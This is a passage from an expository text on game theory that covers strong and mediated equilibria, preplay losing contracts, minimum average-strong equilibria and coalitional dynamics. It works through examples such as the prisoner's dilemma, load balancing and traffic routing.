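If both join, a player who leaves gets at most 0.2, and no outcome gives both players more than 0.6. Joining is therefore a strong equilibrium of the new game. It is also safe, because it is at least as good as the alternatives whatever the other player does. When it is a strong equilibrium for everyone to join, Monderer and Tennenholtz call this a strong mediated equilibrium.

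*Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports Monderer and Tennenholtz's finding that a mediator that asks players only for a yes or no can achieve any mediated equilibrium that a more elaborate one could. In the design from *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021), players also submit a fallback move when they join. The mediator then looks for the moves that give those who joined the highest total payoff without making any of them worse off. If two prisoners both join and submit "defect", they end up cooperating, which is again a strong equilibrium.

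A mediator can also stabilise the partner game. If all three players join, the mediator picks a pair at random and acts at once, so nobody sees the draw in time to exploit it. If one player stays out, the mediator tosses a coin to decide which of the other two names that player, so those two never name each other. If two stay out, the mediator has the third name either of them with equal probability. Each player expects 1 when all three join, and if any two deviate together, at least one of them still can't expect more than 1.

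### Where mediators work

The best-known guarantee is for symmetric games, in which the players are interchangeable. Davis, Liben-Nowell and colleagues report in *Mediated Equilibria in Load-Balancing Games* that, by a theorem of Monderer and Tennenholtz, a mediator can achieve the optimal social cost in any symmetric game. The mediator picks an optimal profile and assigns its roles to the players at random.

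One of their examples, with ten jobs, shows how much this can help. Machine R costs each owner nothing unless all ten jobs are on it, when it costs each owner 1. Machine L always costs each owner 1.01. Each owner is better off on R whatever the others do, so all ten use it, for a total cost of 10. A shared random draw can't change this outcome, because anyone told to use L would use R instead.

A mediator can send one randomly chosen player's job to L and the rest to R, which gives each player an expected cost of 0.101. If anyone leaves, the mediator sends all the remaining jobs to R. A player who leaves alone then has a cost of at least 1. In a larger coalition, either every member has a cost of 1 or at least one member is on L, so the coalition's average cost is never below 0.101. The mediated equilibrium is therefore strong.

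The theorem guarantees that no single player wants to leave, but it doesn't guarantee that every symmetric game has an equilibrium that resists all coalitions. For example, suppose three players vote on how to divide some money, and any two who agree can impose their division. The player with the smallest share can always offer one of the others a better deal, and a mediator who votes for the third player can't stop those two.

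In general, a coalition that leaves knows how the mediator will respond and can choose its best reply. For each coalition that might leave, the mediator therefore needs a response that prevents at least one member from gaining, whatever the coalition does. The outcomes that can be kept stable this way form the β-core. In Aumann's repeated games, players could support these outcomes by threatening endless punishment. A mediator can make a similar threat in a game played only once.

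The guarantee is weaker when players differ, even if they can only deviate alone. Davis and colleagues study two jobs of different sizes on two machines whose delays are proportional to their loads, and weight each owner's delay by job size. Even the best mediated equilibrium can have about 1.21 times the optimal cost. With more general delays and any number of jobs, mediators don't improve on the worst-case bound for the best Nash equilibrium.

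The outcomes a mediator can achieve also depend on what it knows. Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz's *Routing Mediators* compares mediators with different information. One natural class of them can achieve fair and efficient outcomes that are stable even against coalition deviations that help some members and hurt none.

All these mediators need to be trustworthy, because a player who joins gives up control of their move, and a mediator who secretly favours one side could exploit that. If a mediator only sends messages, the players can sometimes replace it with a procedure for exchanging messages among themselves. According to *Strengthening Nash Equilibria* (2023), most such procedures work only if the coalitions are small enough relative to the number of players. The paper removes this limit by giving the players extra actions and counting a joint deviation only if it leads to another Nash equilibrium.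 Three or four players are then enough, but the result is weaker than a strong equilibrium.

### Contracts that punish defection

Players can also change their own payoffs before the game starts. Fligler (2026), in *Preplay Losing Contracts*, proposes that each player agree to lose a fixed amount if they defect. Nobody else receives this money. The penalty for choosing strategy $k$ instead of cooperating is

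$$r_{i,k} = \max_{s_{-i}} \bigl[u_i(k, s_{-i}) - u_i(\text{cooperate}, s_{-i})\bigr] + \varepsilon,$$

which is slightly more than player $i$ could ever gain from that choice. Fligler sets $\varepsilon$ to 1 by convention. Suppose two prisoners get one year each if neither confesses and five each if both do. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other gets ten years. Confessing saves at most five years, so a penalty of six extra years makes silence the better choice in every case.

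Suppose three neighbours can each do a repair that costs the one doing it 3 and benefits each of the three by 2. Skipping the repair always saves a neighbour 1, so the penalty is 2.

| Neighbours who skip | Payoff to each who repairs | Payoff to each who skips, without contract | Payoff to each who skips, with contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 3 | – | – |
| **1** | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| **2** | −1 | 2 | 0 |
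| **3** | – | 0 | −2 |

Without the contract, nobody does the repair and everyone gets 0. Under the contract, each neighbour does better by repairing, whatever the others do, so nobody pays the penalty. No coalition can gain by skipping the repair, even if its members share their payoffs. If the contract takes effect only when all three neighbours sign, each has good reason to sign, because signing raises their payoff from 0 to 3 if the other two sign and makes no difference otherwise.

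Fligler proves that such contracts make joint cooperation the only strong equilibrium of an $n$-player prisoner's dilemma, even when players can compensate one another. This game is defined so that it remains a prisoner's dilemma if some players lose some of their options. Joint cooperation must also have the highest total payoff, because otherwise the players could agree on an outcome with a higher total and share the proceeds.

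Earlier proposals had players pay each other, either to reward cooperation or to compensate for defection. Destroying the money works better against coalitions, because a fine that one member pays to another stays within the coalition. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) combines a mediator with payments that balance among the players, but its guarantee covers only deviations by single players.

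Nobody benefits from collecting a penalty that destroys money. A defector would pay the others to cancel it, and they would lose nothing by accepting. The contract therefore needs an outside enforcer who can observe what each player did and won't agree to waive the penalty. Someone must also know the payoffs well enough to set its size.

### Who would sign?

In the prisoner's dilemma, a contract or mediator lets the players bind themselves, which they otherwise cannot do. The original game still has no strong equilibrium, and the solution is only as reliable as the court or mediator it depends on. But where such an institution already exists, the game with contracts may better describe the players' situation.

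Commitment doesn't settle a conflict between coalitions. In Einy and Peleg's version of the partner game, a preferred partner is worth 3 and the other 2. Under any plan, the player who expects the least and the player who prefers them as a partner can both gain by pairing up. A mediator who acts for the third player can't stop them. If all three considered a contract to follow a random draw, those two would rather sign a contract with each other. The players would then compete over which contract to sign, for the same reason they competed over partners.

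## Minimising the incentive to deviate

Liu and colleagues look for the correlated strategy that coalitions have the least incentive to abandon, without changing the game by adding mediators or contracts. They measure this incentive by the largest average gain per member that any coalition can get from a joint deviation. They call the correlated strategy that minimises this gain a minimum average-strong equilibrium (MASE).

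Write $\mu$ for a correlated strategy, $a$ for the profile drawn from it and $t_B$ for a joint deviation by coalition $B$, which has $|B|$ members. A MASE is a $\mu$ that solves

$$\min_{\mu}\ \max_{B,\,t_B}\ \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{i\in B}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}\bigl[u_i(t_B,a_{-B})-u_i(a)\bigr].$$

The coalition commits to its deviation before the draw, as in a coarse correlated equilibrium. It can't do better by randomising, because the expected gain from a random deviation is an average of the gains from pure deviations.

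Every finite game has a MASE, including games with no strong correlated equilibrium. The gain from each deviation changes continuously with the probabilities in $\mu$, and so does the largest of these gains, since there are only finitely many deviations. The possible choices of $\mu$ form a closed and bounded set, so the largest gain has a minimum by Weierstrass's theorem.

Cooperative game theory deals with an empty core in a similar way. *A Cooperative Game Theoretic Model for Sustainable, Smallholder Carbon Farming* (2026) explains that the least core contains the divisions of a total that minimise the largest dissatisfaction of any coalition, where dissatisfaction is the difference between what a coalition is worth and what it receives. *Algorithmic Solutions for Maximizing Shareable Costs* (2023) reviews several related concepts, including the weak ε-core, which allows a shortfall per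 member. In those models a coalition's worth is fixed, whereas here it depends on what the outsiders do.

### The prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 0.6, 0.2, 1 and 0, only three deviations matter: player 1 always defects, player 2 always defects, or both always cooperate. The table shows the average gain from each, depending on which profile the draw would have produced.

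| Profile drawn | Player 1 defects | Player 2 defects | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Only player 1 defects** | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| **Only player 2 defects** | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| **Both defect** | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |

In the MASE, a fair coin toss determines which player defects and which cooperates. A player who always defects instead gains 0.2 half the time, or 0.1 on average. If both always cooperate, their total payoff rises from 1 to 1.2, so each player also gains 0.1 on average.

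No other correlated strategy does as well. Suppose we pick one of the three deviations at random, choosing each player's defection with probability 1/4 and joint cooperation with probability 1/2. The expected gain is 0.1 if exactly one player would have defected under the correlated strategy, and 0.2 otherwise. So under any correlated strategy, at least one of the deviations gains 0.1 or more. To keep the largest gain at 0.1, exactly one player must defect every time, and each player must do so half the time. If player 1 defected more often than that, player 2 would gain more than 0.1 by defecting too.

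The total payoff is 1.0, compared with 0.4 at the Nash equilibrium and 1.2 when both cooperate. Mutual cooperation isn't the solution because either player could gain 0.4 by defecting.

If each member of a deviating coalition faced a penalty of at least 0.1, no coalition could gain in total by abandoning the coin toss. With any smaller penalty, some coalition could gain in total by deviating, whatever correlated strategy the players used.

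### Whose gain counts?

Averaging assumes transferable utility, because a deviation counts even if some members lose, as long as the others gain enough to compensate them. Averaging also requires comparable payoffs, since multiplying one player's payoffs by ten would give that player more influence over every average. Money is easier to compare between players than personal satisfaction.

Liu and colleagues show that their method also works for other measures, such as weighted sums or the gain of the member who benefits most. The choice of measure affects the answer, even in the prisoner's dilemma:

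| Measure of a coalition's gain | Solution | Largest gain | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average** | Each player defects alone half the time | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| **Total** | Both cooperate 20% of the time; each defects alone 40% of the time | 0.16 | 1.04 |
| **Largest member's gain** | Both always cooperate | 0.4 | 1.2 |

If the largest average gain is zero or less, no coalition can increase its total payoff. This condition is stricter than strong equilibrium because it assumes transferable utility. Martin Hoefer calls profiles that meet it "sum-strong" in *Strategic Cooperation in Cost Sharing Games* (2010). In the cost-sharing games he studies, every strong equilibrium is also sum-strong, but this is not true of games in general.

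A positive minimum therefore does not show that a game has no strong equilibrium. In the partner game, drawing one of the three pairs at random can give a strong coarse correlated equilibrium. But any two players could raise their combined payoff from 2 to 3 by always pairing up, an average gain of 0.5 per player. No correlated strategy brings the largest average gain below 0.5.

A game's only strong equilibrium may not be a MASE. In the earlier example, one player chooses between an outcome that gives it 3 and the other player 0, and an outcome that gives them 2 and 10 respectively. Choosing the first outcome is a strong equilibrium, but in the MASE, the chooser picks the second about 82% of the time. The chooser could then gain 0.82 by always picking the first, and the pair could gain an average of 0.82 per player by always picking the second. If the players can't compensate each other,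 the chooser has an incentive to return to the strong equilibrium.

### A contest between two parties

For small games, a linear program finds a MASE. It chooses a probability for each profile to minimise the largest gain from any deviation. But with 20 players, two options each and all coalitions allowed, the program has about a million probabilities and 3.5 billion deviations.

For larger games, Liu and colleagues turn the problem into a zero-sum game. The correlator picks a profile, and the deviator picks a coalition and its joint deviation. The deviator's payoff is the coalition's average gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the table of gains is the payoff table for this zero-sum game. The correlator's best strategy is the coin toss, and the deviator's is the random choice of deviations used in the proof.

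The algorithm plays the contest repeatedly. In each round, both parties pick whatever would have done best against all of the opponent's past choices, with some random noise added to keep their choices from changing too often. The correlated strategy that draws one of the correlator's past profiles at random is close to a MASE. After $T$ rounds, its error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many rounds. Because each party makes one definite choice per round, the computer never has to store a probability for every profile.

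Each round still requires the computer to find the best of what may be an enormous number of profiles. This is easier when each player's payoff depends on only a few others. Suppose 30 households in a row each decide whether to play loud music, and only next-door neighbours can hear it. The computer can move along the row one household at a time, recording the best result so far for each combination of choices by two adjacent households. It never compares more than eight combinations at once, although the game has about a billion profiles.

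### Why the cost depends on treewidth

The same approach works if the players can be arranged in overlapping groups that form a tree. Two players are linked in a graph if both affect the same player's payoff, including when that player is one of the two. Every set of players who are all linked to one another must fit inside some group, and a player who belongs to two groups must belong to every group between them in the tree. The graph's treewidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes that group as small as possible. It is 2 for the row of households, but 29 if even one of the 30 households hears everyone's music, because all 30 are then linked to one another.

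The work per round grows in proportion to $A^{w+1}$, where $A$ is the largest number of options any player has and $w$ is the treewidth. When $A = 5$, each extra unit of treewidth multiplies the work by five.

Liu and colleagues prove that this exponential growth is unavoidable under the strong exponential time hypothesis. This standard but unproven assumption implies, roughly, that no method for solving logical puzzles is much faster than trying every combination. The proof uses graph colouring, in which linked points must have different colours. Each point becomes a player who picks a colour, and each link becomes a player who makes no choice and gets a payoff of 1 if its endpoints have different colours. The only coalitions are a link and its two endpoints. If the graph can be coloured properly, a MASE must colour it properly, because otherwise some coalition could gain by changing a colour.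 Finding a MASE is therefore at least as hard as colouring the graph.

The running time is also proportional to the number of coalitions that can form. A hundred players can form 5,050 coalitions of one or two players, but more than $10^{30}$ coalitions of any size. Low treewidth is therefore not enough to keep the running time manageable if every coalition counts. In games where each payoff is the sum of payoffs from separate two-player interactions, the algorithm can ignore pairs who don't interact, because their average gain can't exceed what one of them could gain by deviating alone.

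Limiting coalitions to single players doesn't make the problem easy in general. A computer can efficiently find a coarse correlated equilibrium in many large games because it only needs to bring every player's gain from deviating down to zero. A MASE makes the gains as small as possible, which may mean pushing them below zero.

In the example that Liu and colleagues use to prove this, a shared coin flip determines whether everyone in a group should say heads or tails. If they match, each receives the value of the goods that a lottery assigns to them, and otherwise each loses that value. Someone who always says heads matches half the time, so their expected payoff is 0. Anyone who deviates therefore loses the expected value of their goods. Minimising the largest gain means finding the lottery that gives the worst-off person as much as possible, which is NP-hard, or at least as hard as every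 problem in NP.

### Why the smallest gain is harder

Strong equilibrium depends on the smallest gain within a coalition, since one member who doesn't gain is enough to stop a deviation. A closer relaxation would therefore take the smallest gain in each coalition and minimise the largest of these over all coalitions. Liu and colleagues left the difficulty of this problem open in the conference version of their paper, but in the fuller version they prove that even approximating the answer closely is NP-hard.

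The prisoner's dilemma shows where the difficulty comes from. If only player 1 defects, the pair has no deviation that benefits both, because player 1 already gets the highest possible payoff. The same is true if only player 2 defects. But if a coin flip decides between these two profiles, both players expect 0.5 and can gain 0.1 by cooperating. The pair can therefore improve on a mixture of two profiles even when it can't improve on either profile alone. This never happens with average gains, where a mixture's largest gain is at most the average of the largest gains of its parts. Algorithms for the average rely on this property.

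The proof again uses graph colouring, but with three colours. For a graph with 100 points, it constructs a game with 302 players, only two of whom have a choice. The game has a single coalition and 60,000 profiles, few enough for a computer to list. A linear program could easily minimise the average gain in this game, but approximating the smallest-gain version closely enough would show whether three colours are sufficient, a problem with no known fast solution.

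### The exploitability-welfare frontier

Allowing a small incentive to deviate can greatly improve the outcome for the group. Liu and colleagues define a correlated strategy's exploitability as the most that any single player could gain by deviating alone. The exploitability-welfare frontier gives the highest expected total payoff for each level of exploitability. In the prisoner's dilemma, it includes these points:

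| Exploitability allowed | Highest total payoff | How to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0.4 | Both defect |
| **0.05** | 0.7 | Half the time both defect; otherwise one player defects |
| **0.1** | 1.0 | One player always defects |
| **0.25** | 1.1 | Half the time both cooperate; otherwise one player defects |
| **0.4** | 1.2 | Both cooperate |

When only one player defects, a fair coin flip determines which one. Raising exploitability from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.6 to the total payoff, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 adds only 0.2.

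The frontier never becomes steeper as exploitability increases, because players can mix any two correlated strategies. The mixture's total payoff is the average of the two totals, and its exploitability is at most the average of the two exploitabilities. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, players can therefore achieve at least a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the optimal welfare with exploitability at most $\varepsilon$, by following the optimum with probability $\varepsilon$ and a coarse correlated equilibrium the rest of the time.

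The initial gain can be much larger. Suppose a player who cooperates while the other defects gets 0.19 instead of 0. Mutual defection is still the only coarse correlated equilibrium, with a total payoff of 0.4. If a coin decides who defects, the total is 1.19, and neither player can gain more than 0.005 by always defecting. Requiring exact equilibrium would exclude this outcome, which has almost three times the total payoff, even though a loss of 0.005 from changing plans would be enough to deter either player from deviating alone.

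Liu and colleagues compute the frontier by letting only single players and the whole group deviate. The whole group's average gain measures how far the total payoff falls short of the optimum, so giving it more weight favours welfare over individual stability. A binary search finds the weight that fits a given limit on exploitability. With two players and equal weights, the solution is the MASE. The method is efficient when treewidth is low, but even finding the frontier's value at zero exploitability is NP-hard for general scheduling, congestion and network design games.

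### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues compared their algorithm with four standard learning rules, in which each player adjusts their own strategy without considering coalitions. In the prisoner's dilemma, the learning rules reached mutual defection rather than the coin toss.

In the stag hunt, two hunters get 1 each if both pursue a stag and 0.5 each if both pursue a hare. If they choose differently, the one who hunts the hare gets 0.8 and the other gets 0.1. Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria. The learning rules settled on hares, for a total payoff of 1, and the MASE on stags, for a total of 2. A hunter who expects the other to choose at random does better with the hare, which yields 0.65 on average compared with 0.55 for the stag.

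Another experiment had three drivers, each choosing between two roads. The slow road is always worth 0.25 to a driver. The fast road is worth 1 to a lone driver, 0.5 each to two drivers and nothing to three. With two drivers on the fast road, nobody gains by switching alone, and the total value to the three drivers is 1.25. But the two on the fast road could gain 0.125 each on average if one of them moved to the slow road and the other paid compensation.

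In a MASE for this game, a coin toss decides whether one or two drivers take the fast road, and those drivers are then picked at random. The expected total is 1.375, compared with an optimum of 1.5. A single driver, a pair and the whole group can each gain at most about 0.042 per member by deviating, a third of the pair's gain at the Nash equilibrium.

In random games with all coalitions allowed, the learning rules again left coalitions with much larger gains from deviating than the MASE did. This was expected, since only the MASE algorithm is designed to reduce those gains. The best coarse correlated equilibrium came close to the MASE, so in these games, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, a plan could remove most of the incentive for coalitions to deviate without giving any single player a reason to deviate.

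Liu and colleagues also tested games with up to about 100 players, built from random two-player interactions. They allowed only single players and pairs to deviate, and averaged the results over 100 runs for each setting. Under the learning rules, the largest average gain increased with the size of the game.

### Would the players stay?

Among correlated strategies, a MASE minimises the largest gain from deviating, but even a small gain may be enough to make players deviate. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player told to cooperate knows that the other will defect, so the player gets 0 by obeying and 0.2 by defecting. If both players reason this way, both defect.

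Some evidence suggests that people notice such incentives. In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) had people play Chicken, a game in which each player can yield or hold firm and both do badly if neither yields. The players received private recommendations drawn at random from a distribution that everyone knew. According to the working-paper version, people followed the recommendations only if they came from a correlated equilibrium that gave higher payoffs than the available Nash equilibria. The coin toss in the prisoner's dilemma gives higher payoffs than the Nash equilibrium, but it is not a correlated equilibrium, so players would probably not follow it without enforcement.

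The ranking also does not account for how hard it is to carry out a deviation. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both have a largest average gain of 0.4. Either player can get that gain by deviating alone from mutual cooperation, but getting it from mutual defection requires an agreement that both players would want to break. Weighting coalitions differently could reflect this, but choosing the weights would require knowing how easily each coalition can organise.

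The MASE is more useful to someone who can make deviation costly. A fee of 0.1 is enough to sustain the coin toss if players must decide whether to follow it before the draw. If they can wait for their instructions, the fee has to be 0.2, because a player told to cooperate would gain that much by defecting.

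## Efficiency when coalitions keep changing

If single players and pairs can change strategies whenever they gain by it, play in the prisoner's dilemma never settles. There is then no final outcome to compare with the optimum, but average welfare over time can be compared with it instead.

*Stochastic Coalitional Better-response Dynamics and Strong Nash Equilibrium* (Avrachenkov and Singh, 2015) models coalitions that move whenever all their members gain. Play either reaches a strong equilibrium or enters a closed cycle, a set of profiles that it keeps moving among and never leaves. In the prisoner's dilemma, this set contains all four outcomes. Avrachenkov and Singh also let coalitions make occasional mistakes. Every strong equilibrium and every closed cycle survives as these mistakes become rare, whereas in some other models only the most durable results do. Play may therefore go on cycling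 even in a game that has a strong equilibrium.

### A rule for who moves next

To calculate an average, we need to know how often each coalition moves. Bachrach and colleagues use the following rule at every step:

1. Draw a group size $k$ with probability inversely proportional to $k$.
2. Draw a coalition of that size, with equal chances for all of them.
3. Let this coalition switch to the joint strategy that gives its members the highest total payoff, while everyone else's strategy stays the same.

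With $n$ players, the coalition that moves has size $k$ with probability $1/(k\,H(n))$, where $H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/n$. With ten players, one player moves alone in 34% of steps, a pair moves in 17%, and all ten move together in 3.4%.

A coalitional sink equilibrium is a probability distribution over profiles that stays the same after another step of this process. It gives the long-run share of time that play spends in each profile. A game can have several, because the starting point may determine which profiles can be reached.

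In the prisoner's dilemma, each player moves alone a third of the time, and the two move together the remaining third. Together they always switch to mutual cooperation, while a player moving alone always defects. In the long run, they spend a third of the time in mutual cooperation, a third with exactly one defector and a third in mutual defection. The total payoffs in these three cases are 1.2, 1 and 0.4, so the average is about 0.87, or 72% of the optimum, compared with 33% at the Nash equilibrium.

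Coalitions can keep changing without lowering the total payoff. In the partner game, the players keep abandoning one another, but after the first pair forms, there is always a pair, so the total payoff stays at 3, the highest possible.

### The guarantee and its proof

Suppose a game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-coalitionally smooth, the condition that guarantees strong equilibria at least $\lambda/(1+\mu)$ of the optimal welfare. If payoffs are never negative, Bachrach and colleagues prove that average welfare in every coalitional sink equilibrium is at least

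$$\frac{1}{H(n)}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{1+\mu}$$

of the optimum.

Let $s$ be the current profile and $s^*$ the profile in the smoothness condition. After the next step, welfare is at least the total payoff of the coalition that moved, because nobody else's payoff is negative. The coalition chose its best joint strategy, so its total payoff is at least what its members would have earned by switching to their strategies in $s^*$.

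For a coalition of size $k$, that total is $k$ times the average member's payoff. Since size $k$ has probability $1/(k\,H(n))$, the factors of $k$ cancel. Each size therefore adds at least $1/H(n)$ times the payoff that a random member of a random coalition of that size would get from the switch.

Now put the players in a random order. The last $k$ players form a random coalition of size $k$, and the earliest of them is a random member of it. If we add up these payoffs for all sizes, we get exactly the sum in the smoothness condition, averaged over all orders. That condition holds for every order, so expected welfare after the step satisfies

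$$\mathbb{E}[W(\text{next})] \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda\,W_{\text{opt}} - \mu\,W(s)}{H(n)}.$$

In a sink equilibrium, average welfare $\bar W$ is the same before and after a step. Substituting it on both sides gives

$$\bar W \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda}{H(n)+\mu}\,W_{\text{opt}}.$$

This is at least as high as the bound in the theorem, and often noticeably higher. The table compares the two bounds for $\lambda = \mu = 1$, which covers games where players always earn at least their marginal contribution and never lower welfare by taking part.

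| Guaranteed share of the optimum | 10 players | 1,000 players |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong equilibrium** | 50% | 50% |
| **Long-run average, as the theorem states it** | 17% | 7% |
| **Long-run average, from the last line of the proof** | 25% | 12% |

The actual average can be much higher than the guarantee. The prisoner's dilemma meets the condition with $\lambda = 1/2$ and $\mu = 0$, so its guarantee is a third of the optimum, while its actual average is 72% of the optimum.

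Play may take a very long time to approach its long-run average. Bachrach and colleagues therefore also prove that average welfare over the first $T$ steps is at least

$$\frac{T-1}{2T}\cdot\frac{\lambda}{H(n)+\mu}$$

of the optimum. If expected welfare is below $\lambda/(H(n)+\mu)$ of the optimum at one step, the inequality above puts it over that level at the next, so about half the steps must reach it. For ten players and 100 steps, this guarantees about 13%. We can do better by adding up the inequality over all the steps, which replaces the bound by $(\lambda-\mu/T)/(H(n)+\mu)$, or about 25% in the same case.

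### How often does everyone meet?

The rule favours small groups less than it seems to. All $n$ players move together with probability $1/(n\,H(n))$, the same probability with which any given player moves alone. In a company of 1,000 people, an agreement among the entire staff would be as common as a decision by any particular employee alone.

The guarantee depends on the probability of each group size. If size $k$ had some other probability $p_k$, the factor $1/H(n)$ in the proof would become the smallest value of $k\,p_k$. No choice of probabilities can raise that value above $1/H(n)$, so the rule gives the strongest guarantee this proof can provide. If groups above a certain size never meet, the smallest value is zero and the proof gives no guarantee.

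If the ten sellers at the old market could only move one at a time, they would stay there forever with a tenth of the optimal welfare. Under the rule, a coalition of two or more gets to move in 66% of steps. Such a coalition goes to the new market, and the others then follow.

### What compensation changes

Bachrach and colleagues assume that members of a coalition can share their gains, though they do not model who pays whom. The proof relies on gains being shareable, because otherwise a member who would lose from switching to $s^*$ could refuse to take part.

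Compensation can make small groups much more effective. When 50 jobs are shifted in a circle, the only coalition that can make all its members strictly better off is the full set of 50 owners. But two neighbours can swap machines so that one owner's load falls from 1 to 0.01 and the other's stays at 1. A pair that cares about its combined load will make this swap, and 49 such swaps put every job on its own machine.

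Compensation can also lead players away from a strong equilibrium. In the earlier game, where one player chooses between total payoffs of 3 and 12, the chooser personally gains more from the total of 3 and picks it when moving alone, while the pair picks 12 when moving together. The two outcomes occur equally often, so the average total is 7.5, or 62.5% of the optimum, compared with 25% at the strong equilibrium. However, this improvement requires the other player to compensate the chooser, who may take the money and switch back at the next opportunity, so a player who foresees this might not pay.

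### Looking further ahead

Under the rule, coalitions do not look beyond their own move. In *Farsighted Coalitional Stability*, Chwe instead assumes that coalitions act publicly and consider how others might react, how still others might react to that, and so on without limit.

A coalition hesitates to move if further moves could lead to a stable outcome where at least one of its members is no better off than at the start. Each coalition that makes one of these further moves must prefer the final outcome to the one it leaves. An outcome is stable if coalitions have such a reason to hesitate before every possible move from it. Because this definition depends on which other outcomes are stable, Chwe looks for sets of outcomes that satisfy it together, and calls the largest one the largest consistent set.

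Suzuki and Muto (2000), in *Farsighted Stability in Prisoner's Dilemma*, show that this set contains only mutual cooperation when players use pure strategies and can move jointly. A player who defects can expect the other to defect too and both to return to cooperation afterward, so the defector gains nothing in the end. Mutual cooperation gives a total payoff of 1.2, instead of an average of 0.87. If players can only move alone, mutual defection is also stable.

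The prediction becomes much weaker if players can choose any probability of cooperating. The largest consistent set then contains every outcome that gives each player at least what they could secure alone (0.2 here). These outcomes include mutual defection, so the worst stable outcome is no better than the Nash equilibrium.

This happens because pessimistic coalitions stay put if even one chain of reactions could end badly. Suzuki and Muto also consider optimistic coalitions, which move if at least one chain ends well. When these coalitions can move jointly, essentially only efficient outcomes are stable. Farsighted players therefore do better than short-sighted ones only under particular assumptions about what they expect from others.

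Neither version specifies how often each outcome occurs, so there is no average to compare with the optimum. Both versions suit negotiations in which only the final agreement matters. The rule of Bachrach and colleagues is more natural when players collect payoffs at every step.

### Fixed groups and the price of collusion

So far, each coalition has lasted for a single move. A firm or a navigation service may instead act for the same people permanently and minimise their total cost, as if they were one player. The price of collusion measures the harm such groups can do. It is the social cost of the worst equilibrium with the groups, divided by the social cost when everyone acts alone. The price of anarchy instead divides by the optimal social cost. Bhaskar, Fleischer and Huang (2010), in *The Price of Collusion in Series-Parallel Networks*, credit the price of collusion to Hayrapetyan, Tardos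 and Wexler (2006).

*The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks* (Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses, 2009) gives an example in which a group makes even its own members worse off. Suppose 1,000 drivers live in West and 1,000 in East. They can all use a shared road, where every thousand drivers add an hour to the journey. West's drivers also have their own road, which always takes 1.9 hours, and East's have one that always takes 2.8. East's drivers all sign up for a service that minimises their total travel time.

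| | Everyone chooses alone | The service directs East's drivers |
|---|---|---|
| **West's drivers on the shared road** | 900 | 1,000 |
| **East's drivers on the shared road** | 1,000 | 900 |
| **Time on the shared road** | 1.9 hours | 1.9 hours |
| **Total for East's drivers** | 1,900 hours | 1,990 hours |
| **Total for all drivers** | 3,800 hours | 3,890 hours |

The service sends some drivers the long way round to relieve the shared road, but drivers from West take their places. The shared road is as slow as before, and 100 of East's drivers now spend 2.8 hours on the longer route. If the service sent them back while all of West's drivers stayed on the shared road, the journey there would take 2 hours and East's total would rise to 2,000 hours. East would be better off if the service could commit to not rerouting its drivers.

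The price of collusion in this example is only about 1.02. Cominetti and colleagues report another network where drivers acting alone would reach the optimum but groups raise the total delay by at least 17%. Andelman and colleagues note that in other games the harm has no upper limit. Bhaskar and colleagues prove that collusion does no harm on series-parallel networks if all drivers have the same start and destination and delays are convex, meaning each extra car adds at least as much delay as the one before.

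A bad equilibrium between groups doesn't prove that the groups caused it. *Stackelberg Strategies and Collusion in Network Games with Splittable Flow* (Harks, 2011) gives an example in which 100,000 drivers have to use a road that has no delay until more cars join them. Another 1,000 drivers can either take that road, delaying everyone on it by an hour per thousand extra cars, or spend an hour on a different road. If these 1,000 form a group, half of them join, and the total delay is 50,750 hours, compared with an optimum of 1,000. But if each chose alone, they could all join, for a total of 101,000 hours.

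### When players learn

The price of collusion, like the price of anarchy, assumes that play reaches an equilibrium. In *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026) argue that such ratios can badly misstate how players fare while they learn. They study traffic with very many drivers and delays that are polynomials of degree $p$. In equilibrium, the total delay is at most on the order of $p/\ln p$ times the optimum. Under standard learning rules, play may never settle, and the total delay, averaged over time, can be $2^p$ times the optimum.

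This can happen with just two identical roads. Suppose the delay on each road is proportional to the cube of its traffic. In equilibrium, half the drivers use each road, which is optimal. But if all the drivers respond at once to yesterday's delays, they may crowd onto one road today and the other tomorrow. The road in use then always has twice the optimal traffic, so everyone's delay is $2^3 = 8$ times the optimal delay. Standard proofs of convergence avoid this by assuming that drivers adjust in very small steps, scaled to the worst possible congestion. Piliouras and colleagues consider drivers who respond more strongly, to the delays they actually experience.

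Equilibrium ratios can also be too pessimistic. Piliouras and colleagues show that the pure Nash equilibria that give the worst-case bounds for congestion games are unstable, so learning players would almost never end up in them.

A coalitional sink equilibrium avoids part of this criticism because it averages over play that never settles. But its ratio to the optimum, like that of an approximate strong equilibrium, depends on where zero is set on the payoff scale. Piliouras and colleagues identify this as another weakness of efficiency ratios. Adding 10 to every payoff in the prisoner's dilemma would leave every move unchanged but raise average welfare from 72% to 98% of the optimum.

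The guarantee also requires coalitions to take turns. On the two roads, drivers who moved one at a time would soon divide evenly. If several coalitions move at once, each chooses its best response to strategies that the others are abandoning, so it may earn less than the proof assumes, and the bound no longer follows.
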